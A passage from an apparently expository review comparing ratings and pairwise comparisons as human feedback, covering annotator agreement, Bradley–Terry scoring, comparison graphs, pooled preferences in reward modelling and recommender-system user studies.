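Much of this disagreement may come from differences between people rather than formats. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one annotator's comparison matched the majority view of three others, and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the agreement between ratings and comparisons in the same way gives 63.1%, so the two formats disagreed about as often as people using the same format did. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 62.7% sets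 one person against three, but the 59% alone is weak evidence that people want different things when they rate and when they compare.

Bansal and colleagues found that the choice between ratings and comparisons mattered when testing AI systems. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo providing both kinds of feedback. For each new question, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers, along with ordinary Alpaca answers, against those of a stronger model.

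When people compared the answers, ordinary Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained one won 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained reward model raised the win rate by 5 points and the comparison-trained one by 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a system does better when it is tested with the same feedback format it was trained on. Most of the evidence for this comes from the comparison test, where the gap between the two reward models was almost 6 points, while in the rating test it was less than 1. Still, anyone who both trains and tests a system with comparisons may overestimate the benefit.

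### Translations: the case for ratings

The strongest evidence against a general advantage for comparisons comes from machine translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected judgments of 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Each sentence had two translations, from different versions of a translation system. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose the better of two, with a "no preference" option. Some items appeared twice to also test whether each student gave the same answer again.

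These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement:

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, all answers | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| After standardizing each person's ratings | 0.282 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent people | 0.506 (8 of 16 people) | 0.391 (5 of 14 people) |
| Only the items with less disagreement | 0.324 | 0.352 |
| Same person, asked twice | 0.401 | 0.509 |

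The ratings in the third and fourth rows are standardized too. Before any of this processing, the two formats were practically equal. Students repeated their own answers more consistently when comparing, but there were so few students that this difference could be due to chance. They found comparing only slightly easier, giving it 5.7 and rating 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those who rated had trouble weighing different kinds of error and judging long sentences with a few serious mistakes, while those who compared had trouble with translations that were similar or equally bad.

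Alpha may put comparisons at some disadvantage here. Some sentences are much harder to translate than others, so raters can agree simply because they notice that some sentences came out badly. Noticing this doesn't raise agreement among people who compare two translations of the same sentence. On the other hand, Kreutzer and colleagues had picked pairs whose translations differed a lot on an automatic measure of quality, which should have made comparing easier.

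### Why standardizing helps ratings

To standardize someone's ratings, a researcher subtracts that person's average from each rating and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the person's ratings spread. In the earlier example, one rater gave three essays 1, 2 and 3, and the other gave the same essays 3, 4 and 5. After standardizing, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and alpha rises from 0 to 1.

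Standardizing ratings removes each rater's personal average and spread. Comparisons contain neither, so standardizing only gives ratings a benefit that comparisons already have. This may be why the advantage of comparing often looks largest when researchers use raw scores.

People who compare have other habits, such as choosing "no preference" too readily or caring more about fluent English than about accuracy. Kreutzer and colleagues argue that these habits can do more harm in comparisons than in ratings because researchers can't correct for them by normalizing. But standardizing ratings doesn't correct for all of them either, since a rater who cares mostly about fluency will still rank the translations differently from one who cares about accuracy.

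Standardizing also requires enough ratings from each person to estimate their average, and it assumes that everyone rated items of similar quality. If one annotator received worse translations, subtracting the average would hide that they were worse.

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) later wrote of this experiment, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, that the common belief in comparisons "turned out to be false" for machine translation. They cited 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. But those figures exclude half of the people who rated and almost two-thirds of those who compared, with different cut-offs for the two groups. Removing difficult items instead of inconsistent people puts comparisons slightly ahead. The experiment shows that comparisons aren't always more reliable, but it gives much weaker support for the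 claim that ratings are more reliable.

### Learning from each kind of answer

Agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee that a reward model can learn from their answers. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model to predict the students' standardized ratings and used a Bradley–Terry model to train another to predict their choices. Because there were few human judgments, they also trained both on 90,000 translations with automatic scores.

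They then tested whether the reward models gave lower scores to translations that needed more editing to match a human translation. A perfect correlation would be −1. The model trained on ratings reached −0.219, and the one trained on comparisons reached −0.131. When the models were trained only on feedback from the most self-consistent people, the correlations were −0.234 and −0.126. Filtering made the comparisons considerably more reliable but no more useful for training.

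Human unreliability probably wasn't the main reason for this gap. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the students with simulated feedback from an automatic measure, a gap remained, with correlations of −0.257 for ratings and −0.131 for comparisons. They suspect that their simulated comparisons conveyed less detail than the choices of several people, so the test is imperfect. But it suggests that the gap came at least partly from what each format records. Ratings put translations of different sentences on one scale, while each comparison covers only two translations of the same sentence. The test used translations of many different sentences, so a model did better if it predicted which sentences had been translated well relative to the others.

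Finally, Kreutzer and colleagues used the reward models to train a translation system. They measured its quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones. The system's score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings, and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. With unlimited feedback calculated directly from human translations, it reached 32.5, so the small amount of human feedback limited the system far more than the format did.

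Ratings don't guarantee success either. In an earlier project, Kreutzer and other colleagues tried and failed to improve a shopping site's translations with 148,000 star ratings from its users. They blamed unreliable ratings. The feedback on 800 translations in the later experiment was more useful, probably because students fluent in both languages judged them carefully and several people judged each one.

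The caption study found a smaller advantage for training on ratings. Its researchers trained one model on 12,485 average ratings and another on the same number of comparisons. They calculated the comparisons from the ratings, so the experiment tested how much a model loses when it learns only which caption is better. The two models matched the order of the human ratings almost equally well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.811 for the ratings-trained model and 0.800 for the comparison-trained one. The difference was larger for ordinary correlation (0.908 and 0.874), which also depends on the gaps between scores.

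## What the mathematics says comparisons can and cannot recover

Shah and colleagues proved that as people give more answers, the error in the estimated scores shrinks at the same rate for comparisons as for slider ratings, even though a comparison has only two possible answers and a slider has 101. The choice between the two formats therefore depends on how noisy a single answer is in each.

### Why both formats improve at the same rate

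Suppose people give n answers about d items. In Shah and colleagues' model, a rating is the item's latent score plus a random error with spread σ_c (the c stands for "cardinal"). A comparison follows Thurstone's model, in which the perceived gap between two items has an error with spread σ. If each item gets n/d ratings, averaging them leaves a squared error of σ_c² × d/n per item. The total over all d items is

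σ_c² × d²/n.

With 20 items and 400 ratings, each item gets 20 ratings. With a spread of 1, the squared error is 0.05 per item and 1 in total.

When people compare every pair equally often, the total squared error is also proportional to d²/n. The paper isn't consistent about this. Its general theorem gives d²/n, but the proposition that compares the two formats, Proposition 5, prints d/n for what it defines as the total. That is right only as an average per item. The slip affects both formats equally, so the conclusion survives:

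- comparing is better if b_u × σ² < σ_c²
- rating is better if b_ℓ × σ² > σ_c²

The multipliers b_u and b_ℓ depend on how far apart the scores can be relative to the noise, but not on n or d. So comparing is better than rating if one comparison is sufficiently less noisy than one rating, however many items there are. Between the two thresholds, the theorem doesn't determine which format is better.

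When two items are nearly equal in quality, comparing them gives 2/π, or 64%, as much information as an equally noisy numerical estimate of the gap between them. With many such items and many answers, the total squared error from comparisons is then about 0.79 × σ² × d²/n, so comparing is more accurate than rating if σ is less than about 1.13 times σ_c.

Suppose people compare two items by silently rating both and picking the higher. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, their variances add, so σ² is twice σ_c², and comparisons leave 57% more squared error than the same number of ratings. But if the errors are correlated, as Thurstone thought they could be, they partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, comparisons leave 21% less squared error than ratings. The two methods leave equal error at a correlation of about 0.36.

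Comparisons provide much less information about items that are far apart. If the gap is 3σ, the better item wins 99.9% of the time, and one more comparison adds about a 44th as much information as a comparison of two equal items. Shah and colleagues also proved that the worst-case error has no limit if the scores can be arbitrarily far apart.

They extended the result to questions that ask for the best of several items. Showing more items changes the constant but not the rate, as long as the number shown stays small.

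### Why it matters which pairs people compare

How precisely comparisons recover the items' scores depends on which pairs people see. If we draw each item as a dot and connect every two items that people compare, we get a comparison graph. The table shows results for 20 equally good items, with 1,900 comparisons spread evenly over the connected pairs. The errors are standard errors of the estimated gap in Bradley–Terry scores between the two items that are hardest to compare. The last column shows the win rate that a gap as large as the standard error would imply.

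| Pattern | Comparisons per connected pair | Error in the gap | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 10 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Every item against one reference item (a star) | 100 | 0.28 | 57% |
| Two groups of ten, linked by one pair | about 21 | 0.52 | 63% |
| A chain, each item against the next | 100 | 0.87 | 70% |

In the chain, people compare each connected pair 100 times, which measures each gap to within about 0.2. But the gap between the two ends is the sum of 19 such gaps, so its error is 0.2 × √19, or 0.87. In the pattern with two groups, what we know about how one group compares with the other depends entirely on about 21 of the 1,900 answers.

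The total error over all items also grows faster for a chain. Shah and colleagues showed that in the worst case it is at least proportional to d³/n, instead of d²/n for a star or for all pairs. They then tested five patterns of pairs by asking online workers to compare areas, ages and distances, with 140 workers for each task. Comparing every pair generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest.

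The same arithmetic describes electrical circuits. If each comparison is a wire, wires joined end to end add resistance and parallel routes reduce it. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proved that with enough comparisons per pair, the relative error grows with the square root of the graph's resistance, and that no method can do much better. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) extended this approach to uneven graphs, where some items appear far more often than others. Its limit on the error for two items depends partly on the resistance between them and partly on how well connected the whole graph is.

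They also worked out how many pairs are enough when a project picks pairs at random. If each pair of d items has less than about a log(d)/d chance of selection, some items will probably never be compared with any other. For 1,000 items, that threshold is 0.7%, or about seven opponents per item. Their guarantee that all scores become accurate as the number of items grows requires a chance of selection roughly log(d) times this threshold.

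A star design, which compares every item with a single reference item, does nearly as well as comparing every pair and is easy to organise. But it relies on the reference being close in quality to the other items. If the reference is much worse, everything beats it and the comparisons provide little information about how the other items differ.

If no chain of comparisons connects two items, comparisons alone can't place them on one scale. This is the normal situation when AI companies train reward models, because each answer usually appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 models met in 1.7 million comparisons, about 26,000 per model. A reward model can still score the answers because it calculates each score from features of the text,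 so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar answers. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network can approximate the true scores this way, up to an added constant, if the scores vary smoothly enough with those features.

### Why badly calibrated ratings can still beat rankings

Shah and colleagues' model gives each rating an independent error, so it leaves out miscalibration, which doesn't average away when the same person rates more items. Standardizing each person's ratings can correct for some of the miscalibration if each person gives enough ratings. But John Langford tried this with reviewers' scores as program chair of ICML 2012, a machine learning conference, and generally found it "significantly harmful". Many researchers therefore keep only the order of each person's ratings.

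Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that discarding the numbers loses information even if nothing is known about how people use the scale. In their simplest case, two papers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each, and each reviewer scores their paper. A reviewer may use the scale in any way, so long as they would score the better paper higher. Since neither reviewer sees both papers, a method that relies on rankings has to guess which paper is better.

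Suppose reviewer 1 would give the worse paper 0.6 and the better one 0.8, while reviewer 2 would give them 0.1 and 0.3. Choosing the paper with the higher score is right if reviewer 1 gets the better paper and wrong if reviewer 2 does, so it is no better than guessing. Wang and Shah's rule chooses the higher-scored paper with probability

(1 + w)/2, where w = gap/(1 + gap),

and otherwise chooses the other paper. A larger gap between the two scores makes the rule favour the higher one more strongly.

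| Who gets the better paper | Score of the better paper | Score of the worse paper | Gap | Chance that the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 70.6% |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 38.5% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 54.5% of the time. It works because leniency and quality both widen the gap when the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, but offset each other when that reviewer gets the worse one. A misleading gap is therefore always smaller than the correct gap from the opposite assignment. Wang and Shah proved that the rule beats guessing for every possible pair of reviewers, and that no rule without a random element can.

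The proof resembles a solution to the two-envelope problem. Two envelopes contain different numbers, and a player opens one at random and guesses whether the other number is larger. The statistician Thomas Cover suggested drawing a third number at random and guessing "larger" if the opened number is below it. If the third number falls between the other two, the guess is always right. Otherwise, it is right half the time. The player is therefore right more than half the time, whatever the numbers are.

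The advantage can be tiny. If the reviewers' scores were 0.60 and 0.61, and 0.10 and 0.11, the rule would be right only 50.2% of the time. Few authors would accept decisions made by weighted coin toss for such a small gain. More importantly, the theorem shows that someone who already has ratings shouldn't reduce them to rankings, but it doesn't show that rating is better than comparing. In the same idealised model, a single reviewer who read both papers would always identify the better one.

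Wang and Shah limit their argument to careful work such as peer review, where a person's scores and rankings should agree. They exclude quick online tasks, where people may rank items differently from how they score them and often find ranking easier.

### What follows from having no zero point

Comparisons leave an unknown constant in the scores, so they can't show whether the best item is any good. This problem is worse for chatbots because annotators usually compare two answers to the same question. If only these comparisons connect the answers, each question has its own unknown constant. The comparisons then can't show whether the winning answer to one question is better than the losing answer to another, or whether the chatbot should have declined to answer.

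Sun and colleagues argue that much of this doesn't matter. To pick the best of several answers, a system only needs their order. Doubling every score, or making any other change that keeps the order, leads to the same choice. A reward model therefore doesn't have to predict win rates accurately. They suggest replacing the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether an answer won its comparison.

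This argument works when a system can choose separately for each question and each person, but it fails when one choice has to serve several people who disagree.

### Pooling the comparisons of people who disagree

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example with three voters and three options. Here is a version with numbers, in which three people privately value three answers from 0 to 10:

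| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Cleo | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 26 |

C has the highest total, and everyone likes it. But when people compare the options in pairs, A beats both B and C by two votes to one, while C beats only B. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.47, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.47. A system trained on these comparisons would choose A, which is worthless to Cleo.

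No calculation from these comparisons can fix this. Suppose all three people valued C at 1 instead. Every comparison would come out the same way, but the totals would be 20 for A, 10 for B and 3 for C, so A would be the right choice. Because the comparisons are identical in both cases, any method that gets one case right gets the other wrong.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks items by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last, so a candidate's points equal its wins against the other candidates. Ana, Ben and Cleo give A four points in total, C three and B two. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores make each item's expected wins equal its actual wins, so if people compare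 all pairs equally often, the item with more wins gets the higher score.

A Borda count also depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add two mediocre answers that all three people rank just below C. C beats both of them unanimously, but A beats them only by two to one, because Cleo ranks A last. C now wins 75% of its comparisons and A wins 67%, so C comes first even though nobody has changed their mind about A or C.

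Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda order from pooled comparisons matches the order of average values if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This condition is plausible if people disagree mostly through random error. It fails when one option matters far more to a minority, as in their example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one point of value from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 points, the average gain is 3.2 points, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons.

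Ratings would capture these differences in strength only if everyone used the scale the same way. Adding up ratings gives more influence to anyone who uses extreme scores, sincerely or not. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparisons limit how much anyone can exaggerate, but people can still answer strategically. For example, Cleo could make C tie with A by pretending to prefer C to B.

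Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to estimate how widely the value of each answer varies, instead of trying to recover an average. They tested this on a dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, with no label showing the model which standard was used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model that scored each answer by the low end of its estimated range did so for 13.4%, though its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

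Anonymous comparisons may not even reveal which groups exist. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. Asking each person for the best of the three would distinguish the two populations. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue for three-way preferences when annotators differ in ways that the data don't record.

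Some models give less weight to unreliable raters. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) describes a model in which each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. If attentive raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, a rater with a q of 0.6 will choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 65%. In a test with unscreened raters, this model correctly ranked an original image above compressed versions of it, but two rival methods did not. However, the model estimates q largely from how well a rater's choices match the consensus, so it would treat a rater with a clear and consistent minority taste much like one who clicks at random.

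### When strength of preference matters for one person

Even a single person's comparisons can be inadequate if one system has to answer many kinds of question. In Zhao and colleagues' original example, the three voters are questions instead of people, and the options are strategies a language model could use to answer them. A model that can't tell the questions apart has to use one strategy for all of them. Comparisons lead it to the strategy that wins on the most questions, even if another is nearly as good on those and much better on the rest.

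They proved that this can happen to any training method that relies only on comparisons, even with unlimited, error-free answers. In the worst case, the resulting model falls short of the best possible one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. They expect careful reasoning to suffer most, because a model that stops to check its work loses to a cleaner answer on every question where the check finds nothing. The few questions where checking prevents a serious mistake count no more than the others.

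This is a worst-case result, and a good language model can tell many questions apart. If it could always recognise when a check was necessary, Sun and colleagues' argument would apply and the order would be enough. The disagreement depends on how often a model has to do worse on one question to do better on another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) offer some evidence that this happens. They tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a language model directly on people's choices. The average error fell, but for 27% of the prompts the error was higher at the end of training than at the start.

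Whitfill and Slocum also proved that no method can always find the best model from comparisons alone. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, while another makes small improvements to two answers. If the correction is worth 100 points and the improvements 0.2 each, the first model is far better, but it loses two of the three comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that a win rate measures how easily people can tell two answers apart, not how much the difference matters, so the distances that the Bradley–Terry model calculates from win rates can't supply the missing strengths of preference. For example, nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the model assigns the two improvements equally large distances. Most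 datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, which is too few to calculate a win rate.

They therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. For a question about data structures, the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message, and replacing it was worth 6.34. Replacing a chatty explanation of the nuclear family with a more formal one was worth 0.13. The annotators estimated that naming an amount made each judgment take only 6 to 10% longer, which suggests that asking how strong a preference is adds little time once someone has read both answers.

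It is less clear how well the amounts measure strength. A model trained on them predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices, but it was bound to do somewhat better because the other model had never seen any amounts. Nobody actually paid what they offered, and stated prices don't always grow with what is at stake. In the study of migrating birds, separate groups offered about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators at least saw both answers together, which should make the size of the difference easier to judge.

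### Response time as a sign of strength

Another way to measure strength is to time people's choices. Psychologists often describe a choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. If one option is much better, the evidence moves quickly in its favour. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version that gives the same win rates as the Bradley–Terry model, apart from the scale, but also predicts decision times:

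| Gap in value | Share who choose the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices alone can hardly distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 4. In 10,000 comparisons, about 25 people would choose the worse option in one case and about 3 in the other. But the average decision time differs by a quarter. The model also gives a simple formula for the gap:

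gap = average choice ÷ average decision time,

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. With a gap of 1, the average choice is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762, and dividing by the average time of 0.762 gives 1.

Sawarni and colleagues proved that when values are a weighted sum of known features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the values, but only polynomially when response times are added. Their method also beat the usual one in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including one on preferences between images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of model for a system that must adapt to a new person from a few examples. It proves that choices alone are not always enough for this, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

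These results depend on measuring decision time separately from reading time. Researchers often treat the time needed to take in images as constant, but reading time varies with the text. Hui and Berberich's online workers spent far longer reading two web pages than deciding between them, so a slightly longer page could easily hide the difference between a strong preference and a weak one. Some people are also more cautious and take longer over every choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) avoids some of these difficulties by using response times as a rough indicator of preference strength without modeling their full distribution.

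Response times don't resolve Whitfill and Slocum's objection about spelling mistakes, though. People spot a misspelt word instantly but may need a minute to notice a dangerous dose in a medical answer. A method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences would then wrongly rank correcting the spelling above correcting the dose.

### Treating a rating as a comparison

A project that needs both a zero point and fine distinctions can collect both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a model called SCoRa, which treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. People tend to rate an item favourably if its latent score is above the imaginary item's score, θ₀, and unfavourably if it is below. SCoRa estimates θ₀ from the data along with the items' scores, so the ratings supply the zero point that comparisons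 lack.

In the comparison graph, ratings form a star with the imaginary item at its centre. Every item is only two steps from every other, so a few ratings give a rough order of the whole collection. But the best items are all far above the threshold, so a person who likes two excellent films gives both a thumbs-up. More thumbs-up add little information about which film is better, while a direct comparison adds much more.

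Fageot and colleagues tested SCoRa in simulations with 100 items. When ratings and comparisons took the same effort and the items to judge were chosen at random, all mixes of the two formats recovered the scores about equally well, and comparisons alone did slightly better.

Mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the task was changed to resemble a recommender's. Errors in the scores of the best items now counted far more than other errors, and a few items were much better than the rest. Each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. The simulated person rated items first, and SCoRa then used those ratings to select comparisons between the items that looked best. In one version, where the items belonged to five known groups, ratings alone or comparisons alone reached a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores, while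 mixing them reached more than 0.9. The exact split made little difference as long as each format got at least 10% of the budget.

That budget was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, however, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can realistically collect several independent ratings of an item from the same person. Mixing also did better when the budget allowed only 5 to 15 ratings per item, but the gains were smaller. Some of the benefit came from using the ratings to choose better pairs, not from the ratings themselves, because there were no ratings to guide that choice when the whole budget went to comparisons.

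The simulations also assume a single threshold. That suits one person whose standards stay the same, but people who use the scale differently would each need their own θ₀, which takes several ratings per person to estimate. Mixing is therefore most promising when one person can rate many items with little effort and the project mainly needs to order the few best ones.

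## Studies of recommender users who compare instead of rate

Most recommenders that learn from ratings use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar taste. Noise in the ratings therefore carries over into the predictions. MovieLens, a film recommender run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota, lets members rate films from half a star to five stars. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, examined 1,444 cases in which a member had rated the same film twice. The two ratings were identical in only 49% of cases.

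The typical gap between the two ratings was three years, so some members had probably changed their minds or half forgotten the film. But that can't fully explain such noise, which researchers have long known about. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver wrote about it in their 2009 paper *I like it... I like it not*.

The 49% also understates how reliable the ratings are. The scale has ten levels, and the two sets of ratings still correlated at 0.86. When Chen and colleagues ordered a member's films by one set, the order agreed with the other set on 86% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A recommender mainly needs to know the order, so comparisons have less room to improve on ratings than the 49% suggests.

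Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) found in *Is seeing believing?* that users' ratings also move towards the prediction a recommender displays, whether or not that prediction is accurate. Suppose a user would otherwise give a film three stars, but sees a prediction of four and gives it three and a half. The prediction then appears to be off by only half a star instead of a full star, and the recommender learns from a rating that is half a star too high.

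Researchers have to display false predictions to measure how strongly predictions pull users' ratings towards them, because a rating close to an unaltered prediction may only mean that the prediction was good. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) raised or lowered the displayed predictions by a star. They tested seven ways of displaying them and measured how far users' ratings were from the original predictions. Asking users which of two films is better gives them no number to copy, which should weaken the pull. But if each film has a prediction next to it, users may still lean towards the one with the higher number.

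### Are comparisons 20% more stable?

The usual evidence that recommender users compare more reliably than they rate comes from Jones, Brun and Boyer. Their 2011 paper *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons* summarises several studies in which more than 200 people rated or compared films and television series. In a comparison, people could prefer one item or call the two equal. After a 15-day break, comparisons were "20% more stable" than ratings. *Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, their paper on stability from the same year, reports a difference of "almost 20%".

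The figure comes from the original researchers, but neither the summary nor the abstract of the stability paper explains how they calculated it. If 60% of ratings stayed the same, "20% more stable" could mean that 72% or 80% of comparisons did. It could also refer to a correlation or to the average size of the changes.

The definition matters because, as with agreement between annotators, having fewer possible answers produces more matches by chance. Suppose someone has a firm opinion on half of the questions and answers the rest at random. With five stars, a random answer repeats a fifth of the time, so 60% of the person's ratings will stay the same. With three possible answers to each comparison, a random answer repeats a third of the time, so about 67% of the comparisons will stay the same. The comparisons look 11% more stable even though the person is no surer when comparing. Without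 a tie option, 75% of the comparisons would stay the same, and they would look 25% more stable than the ratings.

The number of options could therefore explain some or even all of the 20% gap. The direction of the result is still plausible, because people also repeated their answers more consistently when they compared faces and translations than when they rated them, and the measures in those studies don't depend on the number of options in the same way. But the figure isn't reliable enough to calculate, say, how many ratings one comparison is worth.

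### What the Nancy participants did when they compared

When people preferred one film to another in a comparison, their ratings agreed in 92.5% of cases. Bansal and colleagues found far less agreement between the two formats for chatbot answers, probably because here the same person both rated and compared, and people already had opinions about the films. A recommender would therefore learn mostly the same order from either format.

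But when people called two items equal, they had given them equal ratings only 42.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues think the ratings are at fault, because someone who really sorts films into three groups but has to use five stars will scatter films from the same group over neighbouring ratings. Several participants described doing this. The comparisons could also be at fault, since someone who likes one film slightly more may give it an extra star and still call the two equal when comparing them.

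To see how many levels people needed, Jones and colleagues arranged each person's answers into ranks. Some people used only three ranks and others used nine; the median was five. The typical user therefore made about as many distinctions as a five-star scale allows. But people had spent only three minutes comparing, and more questions might have revealed more ranks.

In one of the experiments, fewer than half of the users gave answers that formed a cycle, and most of those users had only one or two cycles. Jones and colleagues conclude that users are mainly coherent. The small number of cycles is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a cycle can appear only if someone's comparisons form a closed loop, and a person who spends three minutes on scattered pairs may complete few loops. Most of the cycles included a tie, which fits Hui and Berberich's finding that ties between web pages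 are often not transitive.

Jones and colleagues suggest that a recommender could handle a cycle by giving less weight to the answers involved. Alternatively, it could delete the oldest of them, on the assumption that the newest answer best reflects what the person thinks now.

Participants said that comparing was easier than rating, and they preferred it overall. But they felt that ratings gave them more control, perhaps because they couldn't use a comparison to tell the recommender that a film was awful.

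### When every film has five stars

Ratings are least useful for separating the films a user likes best. Brun, Hamad and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Preference Relations in Recommender Systems*, describe a user who gives a film the highest rating, then sees a better one and can only give it the same rating. The ratings then don't show which film the user prefers, although a recommender has to choose which films to put at the top of its list.

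Brun and colleagues tested whether a recommender could work from order alone by converting an existing set of ratings into preferences between pairs. The results were about as good as with the original ratings and sometimes better. Like the test with captions, this shows that a recommender loses little when it ignores the size of the gaps between ratings. It can't show whether people's own comparisons are better than their ratings, because nobody made a comparison and two films with five stars each were still treated as equal.

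Blédaité and Ricci (2015), in *Pairwise Preferences Elicitation and Exploitation for Conversational Collaborative Filtering*, asked users to compare films. Their recommender, which used these comparisons, gave better recommendations than one that used ratings, as measured by precision (the share of recommended films that suit the user) and nDCG (which gives more credit for putting the best films near the top). Users also preferred it, partly because comparing made them more aware of their options.

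Ricci continued this work with Saikishore Kalloori. In their systems, users indicate which of two items they prefer and by how much. *Integrating Ratings and Pairwise Preferences in Recommender Systems* (Kalloori and Ricci, 2018) describes a live test in South Tyrol Suggests, a phone app that recommends places to visit in northern Italy. One version of the app asked for ratings, while the other asked users to compare places and combined their answers with any ratings it already had.

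Comparing led to better recommendations when the user had a clear goal, such as finding a restaurant for dinner with friends. Kalloori and Ricci point out that people normally compare cars before buying one, rather than rate them. A user planning a dinner knows what they need from the restaurant and can judge both options by that standard. Someone who is only browsing has no such standard, and may prefer a museum to a lake one day but change their mind the next.

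The two versions of the app also used different algorithms, and the one with comparisons could draw on two kinds of data. The test therefore shows that the comparison version as a whole worked better for users with a goal, but not how much of the improvement came from asking for comparisons instead of ratings. Studies of some other systems that users liked don't isolate that effect either. In *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Loepp, Hussein and Ziegler, 2014), people chose repeatedly between two sets of films. The system did significantly better than three alternatives in 15 of 24 comparisons, including some on effort and on how well the recommendations fitted, but the alternatives included searching by hand and getting recommendations automatically. Qomariyah, Kazakov and Petrie (2019) found that people shopping for a car preferred comparing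 two cars at a time to searching a standard product list, which isn't a rating system either.

A recommender can also use comparisons and ratings for different purposes. Many earlier systems turned ratings into comparisons and learned only from the comparisons. In *Item Recommendation by Combining Relative and Absolute Feedback Data*, Kalloori, Li and Ricci (2019) instead used comparisons to learn the order of two items and ratings to move the items a user had rated highly towards the top. Their method ranked items better than competing methods on three datasets. This fits the SCoRa simulations, in which mixing the two formats helped when the main aim was ordering the few best items.

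### Netflix and Tournesol

In 2011, when Netflix still used five stars, the MIT engineer Devavrat Shah argued in an interview with MIT News that it should ask customers to compare films instead. He said he might give the same film four stars on a bad day and five on a good one, but his preference between two films would probably last longer. He offered no measurement of this. The 20% improvement mentioned in the article was in using a year of dealers' sales records to predict which cars people would buy, and is unrelated to the 20% figure from Nancy.

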